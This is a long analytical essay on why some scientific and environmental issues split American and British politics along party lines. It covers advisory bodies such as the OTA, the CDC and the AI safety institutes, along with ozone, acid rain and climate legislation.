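Unlike a mistaken belief about the climate, one about a dangerous virus can also kill the person who holds it, so Kahan and colleagues' argument about group loyalty suggests that the people most at risk should have been less influenced by party. *A tale of two pandemics* (Fan, Orhun and Turjeman, 2023) used smartphone locations and 13,334 survey responses to track the partisan gap from April 2020 to February 2021, and found that it did not close even among people at heightened risk of death. People in danger evidently do not always set group loyalty aside, perhaps because, in this case, many had already heard from leaders they trusted that the danger was small.

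The parties have also switched places in their trust in the CDC, but not in their belief in human-caused warming. The president chooses the CDC's leaders, so each presidential election can change both the agency's advice and which party identifies with it. Most climate scientists work for universities and other bodies that the president does not run. Some Americans seem to make a similar distinction within the health agencies. In February 2026, Americans had significantly more confidence in the agencies' career scientists than in their leaders, according to SSRS's *Americans more confident in career scientists at U.S. health agencies than leaders* (2026).

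## What happens to advisory bodies that try to stay neutral

Congress once had an advisory office that answered to members of Congress from both parties, not to the president as the CDC does.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972. According to *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995), members of Congress mainly wanted technical advice that did not come from the executive branch. A committee would ask a question, such as whether lie detectors work. The office's staff consulted outside experts and affected groups, then published a long report on the evidence and Congress's options.

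Six members of Congress from each party supervised the Office of Technology Assessment. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) recounts that John Gibbons, its director from 1979, kept the office out of controversy by avoiding firm positions on policy. In 1991 a joint project of two think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution, described the office as "considered highly credible by members of both parties".

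The political scientist Bruce Bimber, in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, attributes this neutrality to the office's need to satisfy committee leaders from both parties. From 1981 to 1987, for example, Republicans controlled the Senate and Democrats the House, so the office could have lost one party's support by siding with the other. Experts who advise a president, by contrast, have one employer and can gain influence by serving that employer's aims.

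Neutral procedures did not always lead to conclusions that both sides liked. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter wrote a paper for the office on Reagan's missile defence plan, and concluded that the prospect of a near-perfect shield was too remote to guide policy. Pentagon officials wanted the office to withdraw the paper, but Gibbons stood by it after outside experts reviewed it. Later reports also cast doubt on the plan, and some of its supporters came to see the office as an opponent. In 1993 Gibbons became President Clinton's science adviser, which gave Republicans another reason to associate the office with Democrats.

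After the 1994 election, Republicans controlled both chambers and had promised to cut Congress's own spending. Some of them called the Office of Technology Assessment wasteful and hostile to their party. Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman, led an attempt to save it, but Congress ended its funding in 1995.

Resentment over missile defence only partly explains the decision, because the new majority was also looking for savings and the office was easy to cut. Bimber, quoted by Cato Unbound, observed that its policymaking role was less "formalized or institutionalized" than that of Congress's other support agencies. Members rely on the Congressional Budget Office to estimate what a bill will cost, but they could pass any law without a technology report. Neutrality may also have left the office with few passionate defenders, since a report that explains the drawbacks of every option gives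 neither party much to campaign with.

Congress later had the Government Accountability Office, its auditing agency, do some of the Office of Technology Assessment's work. The auditors produced 157 science and technology reports in 16 years and then set up a specialist team. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment* calls that team the nearest thing to a revival of the office.

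### Gun injury research at the CDC

In the early 1990s, the CDC spent about $2.6 million a year on research into gun injuries. In a CDC-funded study published in 1993, Arthur Kellermann and colleagues compared homes where someone had been killed with similar homes nearby. After allowing for other differences, they found that keeping a gun was associated with 2.7 times the odds of a homicide in the home.

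The CDC had no bipartisan board to protect this research and relied on the usual scientific safeguards. Outside researchers applied for grants, and other scientists judged the applications.

The National Rifle Association and its allies in Congress accused the agency of campaigning for gun control. Kellermann's result was useful to people who wanted stricter laws, whatever the researchers intended. The critics could also point to a remark from within the agency that sounded like a policy goal. In 1994 Mark Rosenberg, who ran its injury centre, told a journalist that Americans needed to change how they saw guns, as they had with cigarettes.

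In 1996 Jay Dickey, a Republican congressman from Arkansas, added a sentence to a spending bill barring the CDC from using injury prevention funds "to advocate or promote gun control". As *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* recounts, Congress also cut the agency's budget by exactly the amount it had been spending on gun injuries. The Dickey amendment did not forbid research, but officials could not tell which findings Congress would treat as advocacy, and they had just seen their budget cut. The CDC largely stopped funding gun research. By 2011 Congress had extended similar wording to the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research.

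*Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018* finds that publications on gun violence began a decade-long decline around 2000. Studies already under way in 1996 would have taken years to appear, which could explain the delay, but the decline may also have had other causes.

The Justice Department's research arm kept funding gun research throughout, according to *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research*. Criminal justice researchers mostly study deterrence and police investigations, whereas the CDC had funded research on gun ownership itself as a possible danger. Congress therefore seems to have objected specifically to the gun research most likely to support restrictions on owners.

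Dickey came to regret the amendment's effect, and in 2012 he wrote an article with Rosenberg calling for more research. After a gunman killed 20 children at Sandy Hook Elementary School that December, President Obama told federal agencies that the amendment allowed such studies, but funding returned slowly. Congress confirmed in 2018 that the CDC could do the research and provided dedicated funds in December 2019. *Information Needs and Data Harmonization* reports that the CDC and NIH awarded more than $150 million for it from 2020 to 2022. Researchers still had to work with fragmented data because nobody had paid for a proper data system during the funding gap.

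### Research on online disinformation

The Election Integrity Partnership had less official protection than the CDC because universities and private organisations ran it. The Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, led it with the University of Washington. During the 2020 election, its analysts tracked rumours about voting, such as reports of ballots in dumpsters, and sometimes alerted social media companies to posts that seemed to break the companies' own rules.

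Renée DiResta, who helped lead the project, defends it in *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (DiResta, 2026). She writes that the companies took no action about two-thirds of the time and mostly added a warning label when they did act. To stay neutral, the researchers covered claims about the voting process and invited both the Democratic and Republican national committees to send tips. They also published their findings openly.

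But the most persistent rumours in 2020 claimed that Democrats were stealing the election from Donald Trump, so the researchers mostly flagged posts that helped Trump. In 2021 some of them tracked rumours about COVID-19 vaccines, which Republicans were already more reluctant than Democrats to take.

From 2022, Republican state officials, members of Congress and conservative lawyers accused the researchers of helping the government censor conservatives. RealClearInvestigations (2023) presents the critics' case that the federal agency responsible for election security had got around the constitutional limits on its power to suppress lawful speech by "outsourcing" the work to Stanford. The House Judiciary Committee, under the Republican Jim Jordan, issued subpoenas. In May 2023 America First Legal, a group founded by the Trump adviser Stephen Miller, sued the researchers over what it called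 a "mass-surveillance and censorship program".

The researchers replied that private citizens are free to tell a company that a post breaks its rules, and that the company then decides what to do. They also disputed the critics' widely repeated claim that they had got 22 million tweets censored. That figure came from a count, made after the election, of tweets that mentioned the biggest rumours. But the partnership had cooperated with the federal election security agency, so the connection critics pointed to was real.

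In July 2023, Judge Terry Doughty restricted the government's contact with social media companies in a case brought by Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals. The order also barred officials from working with the Stanford projects, although the university was not a defendant, as Stanford University (2024) told the Supreme Court. An appeals court removed that part of the order.

In June 2024 the Supreme Court rejected the case, *Murthy v. Missouri*, 6–3. It held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to sue, because they had not shown that government pressure was likely to harm them. Scientific American notes that the court did not decide whether the Constitution protects the researchers' activities.

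Doughty dismissed America First Legal's suit on July 1, 2026, also for lack of standing. In the opinion, as DiResta quotes it, he agreed that there was no "factual basis" for the claim that the researchers had coerced a company into censoring the plaintiffs. The rulings therefore went against the critics' specific accusations but did not settle how closely officials and researchers may cooperate.

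The Stanford Internet Observatory had shrunk long before the second ruling. In 2024 it lost most of its staff and stopped studying election rumours, though some work on child safety continued. Stanford denied giving in to outside pressure and said the group's founding grants were running out. DiResta blames lawsuits, subpoenas and political pressure, and says Stanford spent millions on its legal defence. Both accounts could be true, since donors are less likely to fund a group under investigation.

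Technology companies also became more cautious. Before the 2020 election, they announced that they were working with each other and the government against foreign interference. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Michigan Public (2024) that such announcements had become "completely unimaginable".

### Equal rules, unequal results

Even a researcher who treats both parties identically can produce results that help one of them. Suppose a team checks 100 election rumours, of which 80 favour Republicans and 20 favour Democrats, and 60% of each group are false. If the team flags every false rumour and no true ones, it flags 48 that favour Republicans and 12 that favour Democrats. Someone who sees only those totals may reasonably suspect bias, and to check they would need to know how often the team made mistakes in each group.

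An institution with a perfect record would still face some objections, because people also disagree about which subjects deserve study. A gun owner could accept Kellermann's figures and still ask why the CDC was not spending as much to study how often guns prevent crimes. People therefore judge an institution by whom its findings help as well as by how it behaves.

The technology office, the gun research and the election project are known partly because they ran into trouble, so their histories cannot show how often neutrality fails. The Congressional Budget Office has survived since 1974, though it too has published many estimates that embarrassed the party in power. Congress needs the office's figures to follow its own budget rules. Neutral conduct probably helped the budget office keep the respect of both parties, but being hard to replace gave it protection that the technology office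 never had.

### Government AI safety institutes

In November 2023, Britain and the United States each announced a government institute to test advanced AI systems for serious dangers. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the British one, and Joe Biden's administration placed the American one in the Commerce Department. Both institutes changed their names in 2025, after the other main party had taken power in each country.

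Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute that February. Peter Kyle (2025), the Labour technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that it would concentrate on risks such as chemical weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and leave bias and freedom of speech to other government programmes. Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", but The Independent quoted critics, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, in *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The narrower remit keeps the institute away from the disputes about speech that hurt Stanford's researchers.

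The U.S. AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used in the name of national security, echoing the charge against disinformation research. Much of the practical work survived, including tests for risks from cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, took this as a sign of bipartisan support. But Lutnick also told the centre to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, a political task that fits poorly with neutral testing.

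In April 2026 the administration removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days because of his ties to the AI company Anthropic, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. The Commerce Department said only that it had decided to go in a different direction. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July (Mitchell 2026, *SCOOP*), and the head of the centre's parent agency took over temporarily.

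In September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. By November it still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Former officials said the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

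Supporters argue that this arrangement could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics fear that officials will soften or suppress findings that technology companies dislike. Bimber's argument about Congress gives the critics some support, because a body that answers only to the president has less reason to keep the other party's trust. While the centre's reports stay unpublished, outsiders have little means of checking whether its work is still impartial.

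The British institute is in a stronger position. Its budget is about eight times the American centre's $10 million a year, and it has continued under both Conservative and Labour governments. It has also developed closer ties to the government. In September 2026, Jade Leung became both its vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

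*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder. The institute's tests could provide evidence for binding rules, but it has relied on AI companies' voluntary cooperation to examine their models before release.

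## Problems and countries where the split stayed smaller

Americans divided by party over both climate change and COVID-19, so any feature the two subjects share can look like a cause of the division. Ozone depletion and acid rain are useful for testing such explanations. In both cases, scientists warned that an industry was causing harm, and Republican presidents supported costly limits on that industry.

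### The ozone layer

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. In the early 1970s, two chemists at the University of California, Frank Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, began to suspect that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were destroying this ozone. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans. The United States banned them in aerosol sprays in 1978, and in 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer.

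Officials in the Reagan administration disagreed about what to do next. According to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted a treaty with deep cuts, while Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and the White House budget office resisted. Some opponents questioned the science. Paul Gigot, a White House adviser who later ran the Wall Street Journal's editorial page, warned that the administration could find itself "allied with Germany's Green Party".

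In May 1987 the president's Council of Economic Advisers, which had initially been sceptical, estimated that freezing CFC production and then cutting it by 20% would prevent about 992,900 American deaths, with benefits roughly 100 times the costs. The State Department also feared that without a treaty, courts would force the EPA to restrict American companies alone. In June, Reagan overruled Hodel's side and approved every option the State Department had recommended. The White House chose not to publicise the decision, so voters heard little about a dispute within one party.

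Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol that September. It required a freeze, a 20% cut by 1994 and a further 30% cut by 1999. The Senate approved it unanimously after two minutes of debate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Ratifies Pact on Ozone*.

DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, changed its position too late to explain the vote, although the change is a popular explanation for this success. In 1986 a DuPont spokesman saw "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation", according to *This Day in History*. In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. He told the Senate that the evidence did "not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", as quoted in the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. The Senate voted on March 14. A scientific panel then reported ozone losses of 1.7% to 3%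 over the Northern Hemisphere, and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs as substitutes became available. NJIT's chronology *Additional Dates of Interest* puts the announcement three weeks after the refusal.

Substitutes probably still mattered. A chemical company that stops selling CFCs can sell the replacement, whereas a coal company has no such product. Substitutes also help explain why ozone policy kept Republican support after the parties had moved apart on climate. In September 2022 the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment, which limits some CFC replacements because they are powerful greenhouse gases (C2ES's *The Montreal Protocol*). The Senate was evenly split between the parties, so the amendment, in effect a climate treaty, needed many Republican votes to reach the required two-thirds. The fact that politicians settled ozone policy in the 1980s is therefore not the only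 reason it escaped division.

### Acid rain

Coal-fired power plants release sulphur dioxide, which turns into acid in the air and falls in rain on lakes and forests. George H. W. Bush proposed a law to reduce this acid rain in June 1989. According to the EPA's chronology, John Dingell, a Democratic committee chairman, introduced Bush's bill in the House with 146 cosponsors, and John Chafee, a Republican, introduced it in the Senate.

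The law capped total emissions and gave plants allowances that they could use or sell. Suppose two plants must cut 20 tons between them, and the first can cut for $100 a ton and the second for $500. If a rule makes each plant cut 10 tons, the total cost is $1,000 + $5,000 = $6,000. If the first plant cuts all 20 tons and sells 10 spare allowances to the second for $300 each, the total cost is $2,000. The first plant profits by $1,000, and the second pays $3,000 instead of $5,000.

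In the Senate's first vote on the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which contained this plan, 39 of 45 Republicans and 50 of 55 Democrats voted in favour (ProPublica's *Senate Vote 55*). Opposition depended more on geography than on party. All five Democrats who voted against the amendments represented West Virginia, Illinois or Ohio, where the coal industry and coal-burning power companies had most to lose.

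Large majorities of both parties agreed on one major law that year but voted differently on most others. The League of Conservation Voters' *1990 Scorecard* (1990) gave House Democrats an average of 68% and House Republicans 40%, with a slightly wider gap in the Senate.

The limits applied to 263 generating units from 1995 and to about 3,200 from 2000. Emissions from power plants fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 5.1 million in 2010. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) puts the cost at $0.5 billion to $2 billion a year, substantially below the forecasts. The best-known forecast, the Bush administration's $20 billion a year, is not comparable because it covered the whole Senate bill, including measures against smog and toxic chemicals (Oil & Gas Journal's *Senate Passes Clean Air Act Amendments* (1990)).

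Trading only partly explains the low cost. Congress had deregulated the railways by 1980, which made it much cheaper to bring low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to plants in the Midwest. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early reductions to this change.

Later estimates put the law's total benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year. Almost all of this came from an unexpected improvement in health, because people breathed fewer fine particles. Lakes and forests recovered more slowly than scientists had hoped. Some studies in 1990 had expected the benefits only to equal the costs, so the prospect of benefits this large does not explain why Congress passed the law.

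When House Democrats proposed the same kind of trading for carbon dioxide in 2009, only 4% of House Republicans supported it, even though Republicans had championed the approach before. Conservatives attacked the plan as "cap-and-tax", which was easier to do than with the 1990 law because the carbon plan covered the whole economy and President Obama's budget had counted on selling all the allowances. The 1990 law gave power plants theirs for free.

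### Left and right in other countries

AI Impacts argues that the American split over the environment was not inevitable, partly because other countries avoided one. Its main evidence is a 2021 Pew survey of 17 advanced economies. Pew found no significant political gap in seven of them (Britain, France, Spain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore), and found that the American gap was almost twice as wide as any other.

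The first claim is too strong. Bell, Poushter and colleagues (2021) measured political ideology in only 14 of the 17 places they surveyed for *In Response to Climate Change*. AI Impacts counts ten places with a gap, so it can have evidence of no gap in at most four.

The answer also depends on the survey question. AI Impacts used a question about people's willingness to change how they live and work. On another question in the same survey, about whether climate change would harm them personally, the left was more worried than the right in all 14 countries. The table gives the gap in points between left and right, which is not quite the same as a gap between parties.

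| Country | Willing to change how they live | Worried about personal harm |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 49 | 59 |
| Australia | 23 | 41 |
| Netherlands | 25 | 35 |
| Canada | 26 | 30 |

The gap between liberals and conservatives was widest in the United States on both questions, but on personal harm it was only about 1.4 times Australia's. According to the Press Herald, 90% of liberals and 84% of conservatives in South Korea were worried, a gap of only six points.

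AI Impacts also found no correlation between how divided a country is in general and how divided it is over the environment. France and South Korea, for example, have bitter party politics but little disagreement about climate. This suggests that general polarization is not the whole explanation. But with only 14 countries, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant, so a moderate one could easily go undetected.

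Newer data show division spreading in Europe. In 15 of the 25 countries covered by *Global climate change as a threat* (Poushter, Fagan and colleagues, 2025), people on the left were much more likely than people on the right to see climate change as a major threat. The gap was still widest in the United States, where 84% of the left and 20% of the right held this view. In Poland, the share of people on the right who held it fell from 63% to 40% in three years. In Germany, 25% of people who liked the right-wing populist party Alternative for Germany saw climate change as a major threat, compared with 78% of those who disliked the party. Comparing left with right can hide a division like this because many people on the right do not support populist parties.

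In the same survey, around 80% of people in Japan and South Korea called climate change a major threat. Agreement this wide limits the possible gap between left and right. If a country's people are split evenly between the two sides and 80% of them agree, the gap can be at most 40 points, with 100% agreeing on one side and 60% on the other.

### Britain's consensus and its decline

In October 2008, 131 Conservative MPs voted for the Climate Change Act and five voted against it. The act set a legally binding target for cutting emissions by 2050. Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does* (2025) recounts that it began as a draft bill from Friends of the Earth campaigners, which three MPs, one from each main party, introduced in 2005. David Cameron, who became Conservative leader that December and wanted to improve his party's image, took up the idea and pressed the reluctant Labour government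 to act. David Miliband, the environment secretary, worried that Labour would become the only major party against the bill.

Heninger believes American environmentalists neglected to find this kind of ally on the right. The British campaigners did seek support from all sides, but they were also lucky that a Conservative leader needed a popular new cause.

In 2019 Theresa May's Conservative government raised the target to net zero, meaning the country would add no more greenhouse gas to the air than it removed. Rishi Sunak began to retreat from some of the policies in 2023. In October 2025 his successor as party leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the act, though she still accepted climate change was real. Reform UK, a populist party to their right, promised to "ditch net-zero" and overtook the Conservatives in the polls. When the Commons voted on the next limit on emissions in June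 2026, all 85 Conservatives and all six Reform MPs who took part opposed it, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). The limit passed by 329 votes to 93.

British voters are less divided than their MPs, and the country's disagreement is for now more about climate policy than about the science. King's College London's *UK's sense of urgency on net zero and support for climate policies* (2026) describes a survey from August 2025, two months before Badenoch's promise. In it, 79% of people who had voted Labour in 2024 supported reaching net zero by 2050 or sooner, compared with 53% of Conservative voters and 26% of Reform voters. Many opponents object mainly to the cost. More in Common's *Local and Devolved Elections Climate Report* (2026) found that Reform supporters were more likely to be worried about climate change than not, although about two-thirds opposed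 measures against it.

More in Common concludes that party leaders have moved much further than the public, which suggests that leaders moved first, as in the United States. But the share of voters who wanted net zero before 2050 fell from 54% in 2021 to 29% in 2025, during a period of high energy bills, so Sunak and Badenoch may also have been responding to voters. Reform probably both attracted people who already had doubts and encouraged those doubts.

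### Comparing the explanations

| Possible cause | Ozone, US | Acid rain, US | Climate, US | Climate, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bore the cost | CFC makers and users | Coal plants, their customers and some mines | Fossil fuel producers and most energy users | Fossil fuel producers and most energy users |
| Firms affected | Few makers, many users | Owners of 263, then about 3,200 generating units | Most of the economy | Most of the economy |
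| Affordable remedy | Substitutes on the way | Yes | Rarely in the 1990s | Partly |
| When benefits appeared | Over decades | Health soon, nature slowly | Over decades | Over decades |
| Remedy suited both parties | Yes | Yes | Seldom | Until about 2023 |
| Leaders on the right | In favour | In favour | Mixed, then mostly opposed | In favour until about 2023 |
| Party split | Small | Small | Very large | Small, then growing |

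The long wait for benefits cannot explain the American split over climate, because the ozone layer also takes decades to recover. Rival experts alone cannot explain it either, because Oreskes and Conway describe sceptical scientists who were active in the debates over both ozone and acid rain but failed to win over a party.

The size of the cost and the number of firms affected fit the three American cases well but fit Britain badly, since Conservatives there supported an expensive, economy-wide policy for about 15 years. The explanation that the split stays smaller when a remedy suits both parties fits every case, but it is partly circular, because the best evidence that the remedy suited them is that they voted for it.

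The position of leaders on the right also matches all four cases, and it comes closer to being a cause. But their positions probably depend partly on cost, since a cheap remedy makes a policy easier for conservative leaders to support, and their support then gives voters no reason to divide. Reagan had an estimate that the benefits of protecting the ozone layer were 100 times the costs, and no economist could have given him a similar estimate for ending the use of coal. The British case suggests that leaders can maintain a consensus even when the remedy is expensive, but that it may not survive a change of leader or a rise in energy bills.

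Four cases are too few to separate this many causes. The cases are also not independent, because the ozone and acid rain decisions came within three years of each other in the same country, and politicians in one country copy those in another. Each case happened only once, so nobody can check how much of the outcome was luck. Macy and colleagues could check this in their experiment because they ran the same issues in several separate groups of participants.

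Studying only the fields that split would be worse, because it could make a common trait look like a cause. Suppose 80 of 100 technical fields each had a politician from one party as a champion, and 10 of the 100 later split along party lines. If eight of those 10 had a champion, a researcher who looked only at them might blame the champions. But 72 of the 90 fields that did not split also had one. The rate is 80% in both groups, so having a champion did not make a split more likely.

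Ozone and acid rain bias the sample in the other direction, because people remember them as successes. A fairer study would list every pollutant that American regulators wanted to restrict in 1985, before anyone knew which ones would divide the parties. The list would include lead in gasoline, which Reagan's EPA phased out through an earlier trading programme that saved about $250 million a year compared with conventional rules.

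## Whether alignment with one party helps or harms a cause

A cause that loses supporters in one party can still benefit overall if the other party becomes more committed to it. Suppose a country has two parties of equal size, and 60% of each party's supporters want action on some problem. Neither party gains much by prioritizing it. If support is instead 90% in one party and 30% in the other, national support is still 60%, but the first party's leaders have a strong reason to act when they govern.

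Heninger argues that American environmentalism did not come out ahead, and supports this with evidence about public opinion, legislation and presidents' decisions.

### Opinion, laws and presidents since 1990

In 1990, more than 70% of both parties' supporters thought the country spent too little on the environment. Total support fell over the next 20 years because Republicans turned against such spending. Gallup's totals on global warming were roughly flat from 2001 to 2021. Heninger also checked how often environmental terms appeared in books, as a rough measure of public attention. Mentions of acid rain, deforestation and endangered species peaked in the early 1990s. Mentions of climate change levelled off around 1990 and didn't grow again until the mid-2000s.

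These figures are evidence against the idea that an issue needs a partisan fight to become popular. They are weaker evidence that the fight did harm, because nobody knows what support would have been without the partisan split. Writers also had less reason to mention acid rain once Congress had acted on it, and support for environmental spending depends partly on who is president.

Heninger listed the major federal environmental laws and amendments since 1945 and found that Congress passed far more of them from the 1960s to the 1980s than before or since. The Senate also approved four environmental treaties unanimously in the 1970s and 1980s, but never approved four others that the United States signed between 1989 and 2001.

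Some of this slowdown would probably have happened anyway. Congress had few environmental laws to build on in 1970, while later presidents could regulate new pollutants under existing laws. Congress also passed fewer laws of every kind after the 1980s. And a count of laws gives an amendment as much weight as a programme costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

Heninger's evidence on presidents is harder to dismiss. Clinton signed the Kyoto Protocol and George W. Bush rejected it. Obama joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, in which countries set their own emissions targets. Trump left it, Biden rejoined, and Trump ordered another withdrawal on the first day of his second term.

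### What Democrats passed alone

One argument for relying on a committed party draws on a failed attempt at compromise. The Waxman–Markey bill to cap emissions passed the House in 2009 but never came to a vote in the Senate. Its main backer was the United States Climate Action Partnership, an alliance of companies and environmental groups. According to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013), the political scientist Theda Skocpol found that the partnership had concentrated on making deals in Congress and neglected its own supporters. It expected businesses to deliver the Republican votes it needed because it could not rely on Democrats from coal and oil states.

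Those votes never came. *Naming the Problem* (Skocpol 2013) argues that businesses no longer had the most influence over Republicans, because the conservative movement had become more radical. Grist, an environmental magazine, agrees. Skocpol also compares the climate campaign with the one for health insurance reform, which Congress passed in 2010 without a Republican vote.

The comparison suggests that climate campaigners courted the wrong people, but not that a better campaign would have won. Health reform promised insurance to millions of people, whereas a cap on emissions threatened to raise everyone's energy bills. Most Senate bills also need 60 of 100 votes to get past determined opponents, and Democrats held 60 seats only briefly. Several of those senators came from coal states.

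In 2022 Democrats avoided both problems. They wrote the Inflation Reduction Act as a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate but has to deal mainly with taxes and spending. The act therefore paid people and companies to use clean energy rather than setting limits on emissions. Vice President Kamala Harris broke a 50–50 tie in the Senate, and the House passed the bill 220 to 207 with no Republican votes in favor (Pecorin and Murray, 2022, *Democrats pass major health, climate and tax bill along party lines*). The Washington Times (2022) put its climate spending at roughly $375 billion, a record.

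Democrats had no votes to spare, so they had to satisfy their most reluctant senator, Joe Manchin of West Virginia, and the talks took more than a year. Still, the REPEAT Project, a group of energy modellers led from Princeton University, estimated that the law would cut American emissions by roughly 1 billion tons by 2030. Twenty years of seeking Republican votes had not produced a comparable law.

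### How much of it lasted

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, was "confident the Inflation Reduction Act will endure", Fortune (2022) reported. Three years later Republicans, who then controlled Congress and the presidency, cut the act back through the same budget procedure Democrats had used to pass it.

Their law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, ended tax credits for electric vehicles in September 2025. Wind and solar projects can still claim credits if construction began before July 4, 2026, or if they are running by the end of 2027. But *Taking Stock 2025* (King, Kolus and colleagues, 2025) describes how the law kept the credits for existing nuclear plants and carbon capture, and extended the one for biofuels. Batteries and clean power sources other than wind and solar also keep their credits into the 2030s. Trump had issued orders promoting nuclear power and restricting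 wind and solar, so several of the surviving credits were for technologies that Republicans also favoured.

However, support from both parties did not guarantee that climate funding would survive. *Impacts of the One Big Beautiful Bill On The US Energy Transition* (Jenkins, Farbes and Haley, 2025) reports that the 2025 law also withdrew unspent climate money from the 2021 infrastructure law, which had passed with Republican votes.

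The table shows how far the research firm Rhodium Group expected American emissions to fall below their 2005 level in two outlooks, one from before these changes and one from after. The 2030 figures in the 2024 outlook come from RTO Insider's *Rhodium*.

| Forecast | Cut by 2030 | Cut by 2035 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's policies continue | 25–27% | 40–44% | Jenkins and colleagues |
| Trump's executive actions only | 22% | 32% | Jenkins and colleagues |
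| Executive actions and the 2025 law | 20% | 25% | Jenkins and colleagues |
| Rhodium's 2024 outlook | 32–43% | 38–56% | RTO Insider; King and colleagues |
| Rhodium's 2025 outlook | 25–29% | 26–35% | King and colleagues |

Emissions were already 18% below the 2005 level in 2023, so most of the further reduction once expected by 2035 is no longer forecast. The REPEAT Project's figures are a better guide to the effect of policy than Rhodium's, because they compare different policies in the same model. Rhodium's outlooks also changed with expectations about the economy and electricity demand.

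The REPEAT Project estimates that Trump's executive actions will shrink the projected cut in US emissions by 8 to 12 percentage points by 2035, and that the new law will shrink it by another 7, or about 470 million tons a year. Laws are harder to reverse than regulations, but the Inflation Reduction Act lost many of its main credits within three years. The table does not show how much of the act's effect remains, because it includes no forecast of emissions if the act had never passed.

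Biden's policies would also have fallen short of the US pledge under the Paris Agreement to cut emissions by 50–52% by 2030. The REPEAT Project estimated that a Democratic president and Congress had put the country on course for about half of that cut.

The forecast effects are not yet visible in actual emissions. *Preliminary US Greenhouse Gas Emissions Estimates for 2025* (Gaffney and King, 2026) estimates that emissions rose by 2.4% in 2025, after two years of decline. But the Institute for Energy Research, a think tank critical of renewable subsidies, notes that Rhodium considered the rollbacks too recent to have affected that figure.

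### The end of federal climate rules

In 2009 the EPA formally found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" gave the agency the legal basis for limiting emissions from vehicles. On February 12, 2026, the EPA rescinded the finding and repealed all greenhouse gas standards for cars and trucks (EPA's *Final Rule*). In September it repealed most of Biden's limits on power plants and proposed to remove the rest. EPA (2026) expects this change to save $310 billion.

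By contrast, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that the completed and planned rollbacks would cause 95,000 early deaths from dirtier air between 2032 and 2050. It also estimates that for power plants, the lost health benefits alone are worth more than twice the savings.

The agency mainly argued that the Clean Air Act gives it no power to regulate these gases, and avoided a debate over climate science, according to the law firm Jackson Walker's *EPA Rescinds Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding, Repeals All Vehicle GHG Standards*. It had at first relied on a draft report by a group of climate sceptics. States, cities and environmental groups challenging the decision say the agency replaced that report with a new analysis that nobody outside had been able to examine. Menton (2026), a critic of their case, quotes their court filing at length in *D.C. Circuit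 Endangerment Finding Litigation*.

By early December, no court had made a final ruling on the vehicle or power plant repeals (Johansson 2026, *GHG Standards Repeal*). The legal argument for the repeals matters more than the individual rules. If a president only repeals a regulation, the next one can reinstate it. But if judges agree that the Clean Air Act does not cover greenhouse gases, a future Democratic president would need a new law from Congress to restore the rules. CBS News' *EPA to eliminate limits on climate pollution from power plants* reports that the power plant repeal could have the same effect. Federal climate policy would then stop changing back and forth and settle where opponents of regulation want it.

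### Cheap solar power and batteries

Some people think that the partisan split did little lasting damage, because solar power and batteries became cheap enough to spread without political agreement. The cost of such technologies tends to fall by a fixed share each time total production doubles:

cost after *n* doublings = starting cost × (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If *r* is 20%, ten doublings reduce the cost to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11% of its starting level. Sales in any country add to the total, so American campaigners benefited from subsidies and factories abroad. Manufacturers keep what they learned under a subsidy even if Congress ends it, so a policy that lasts only a few years can have a permanent effect.

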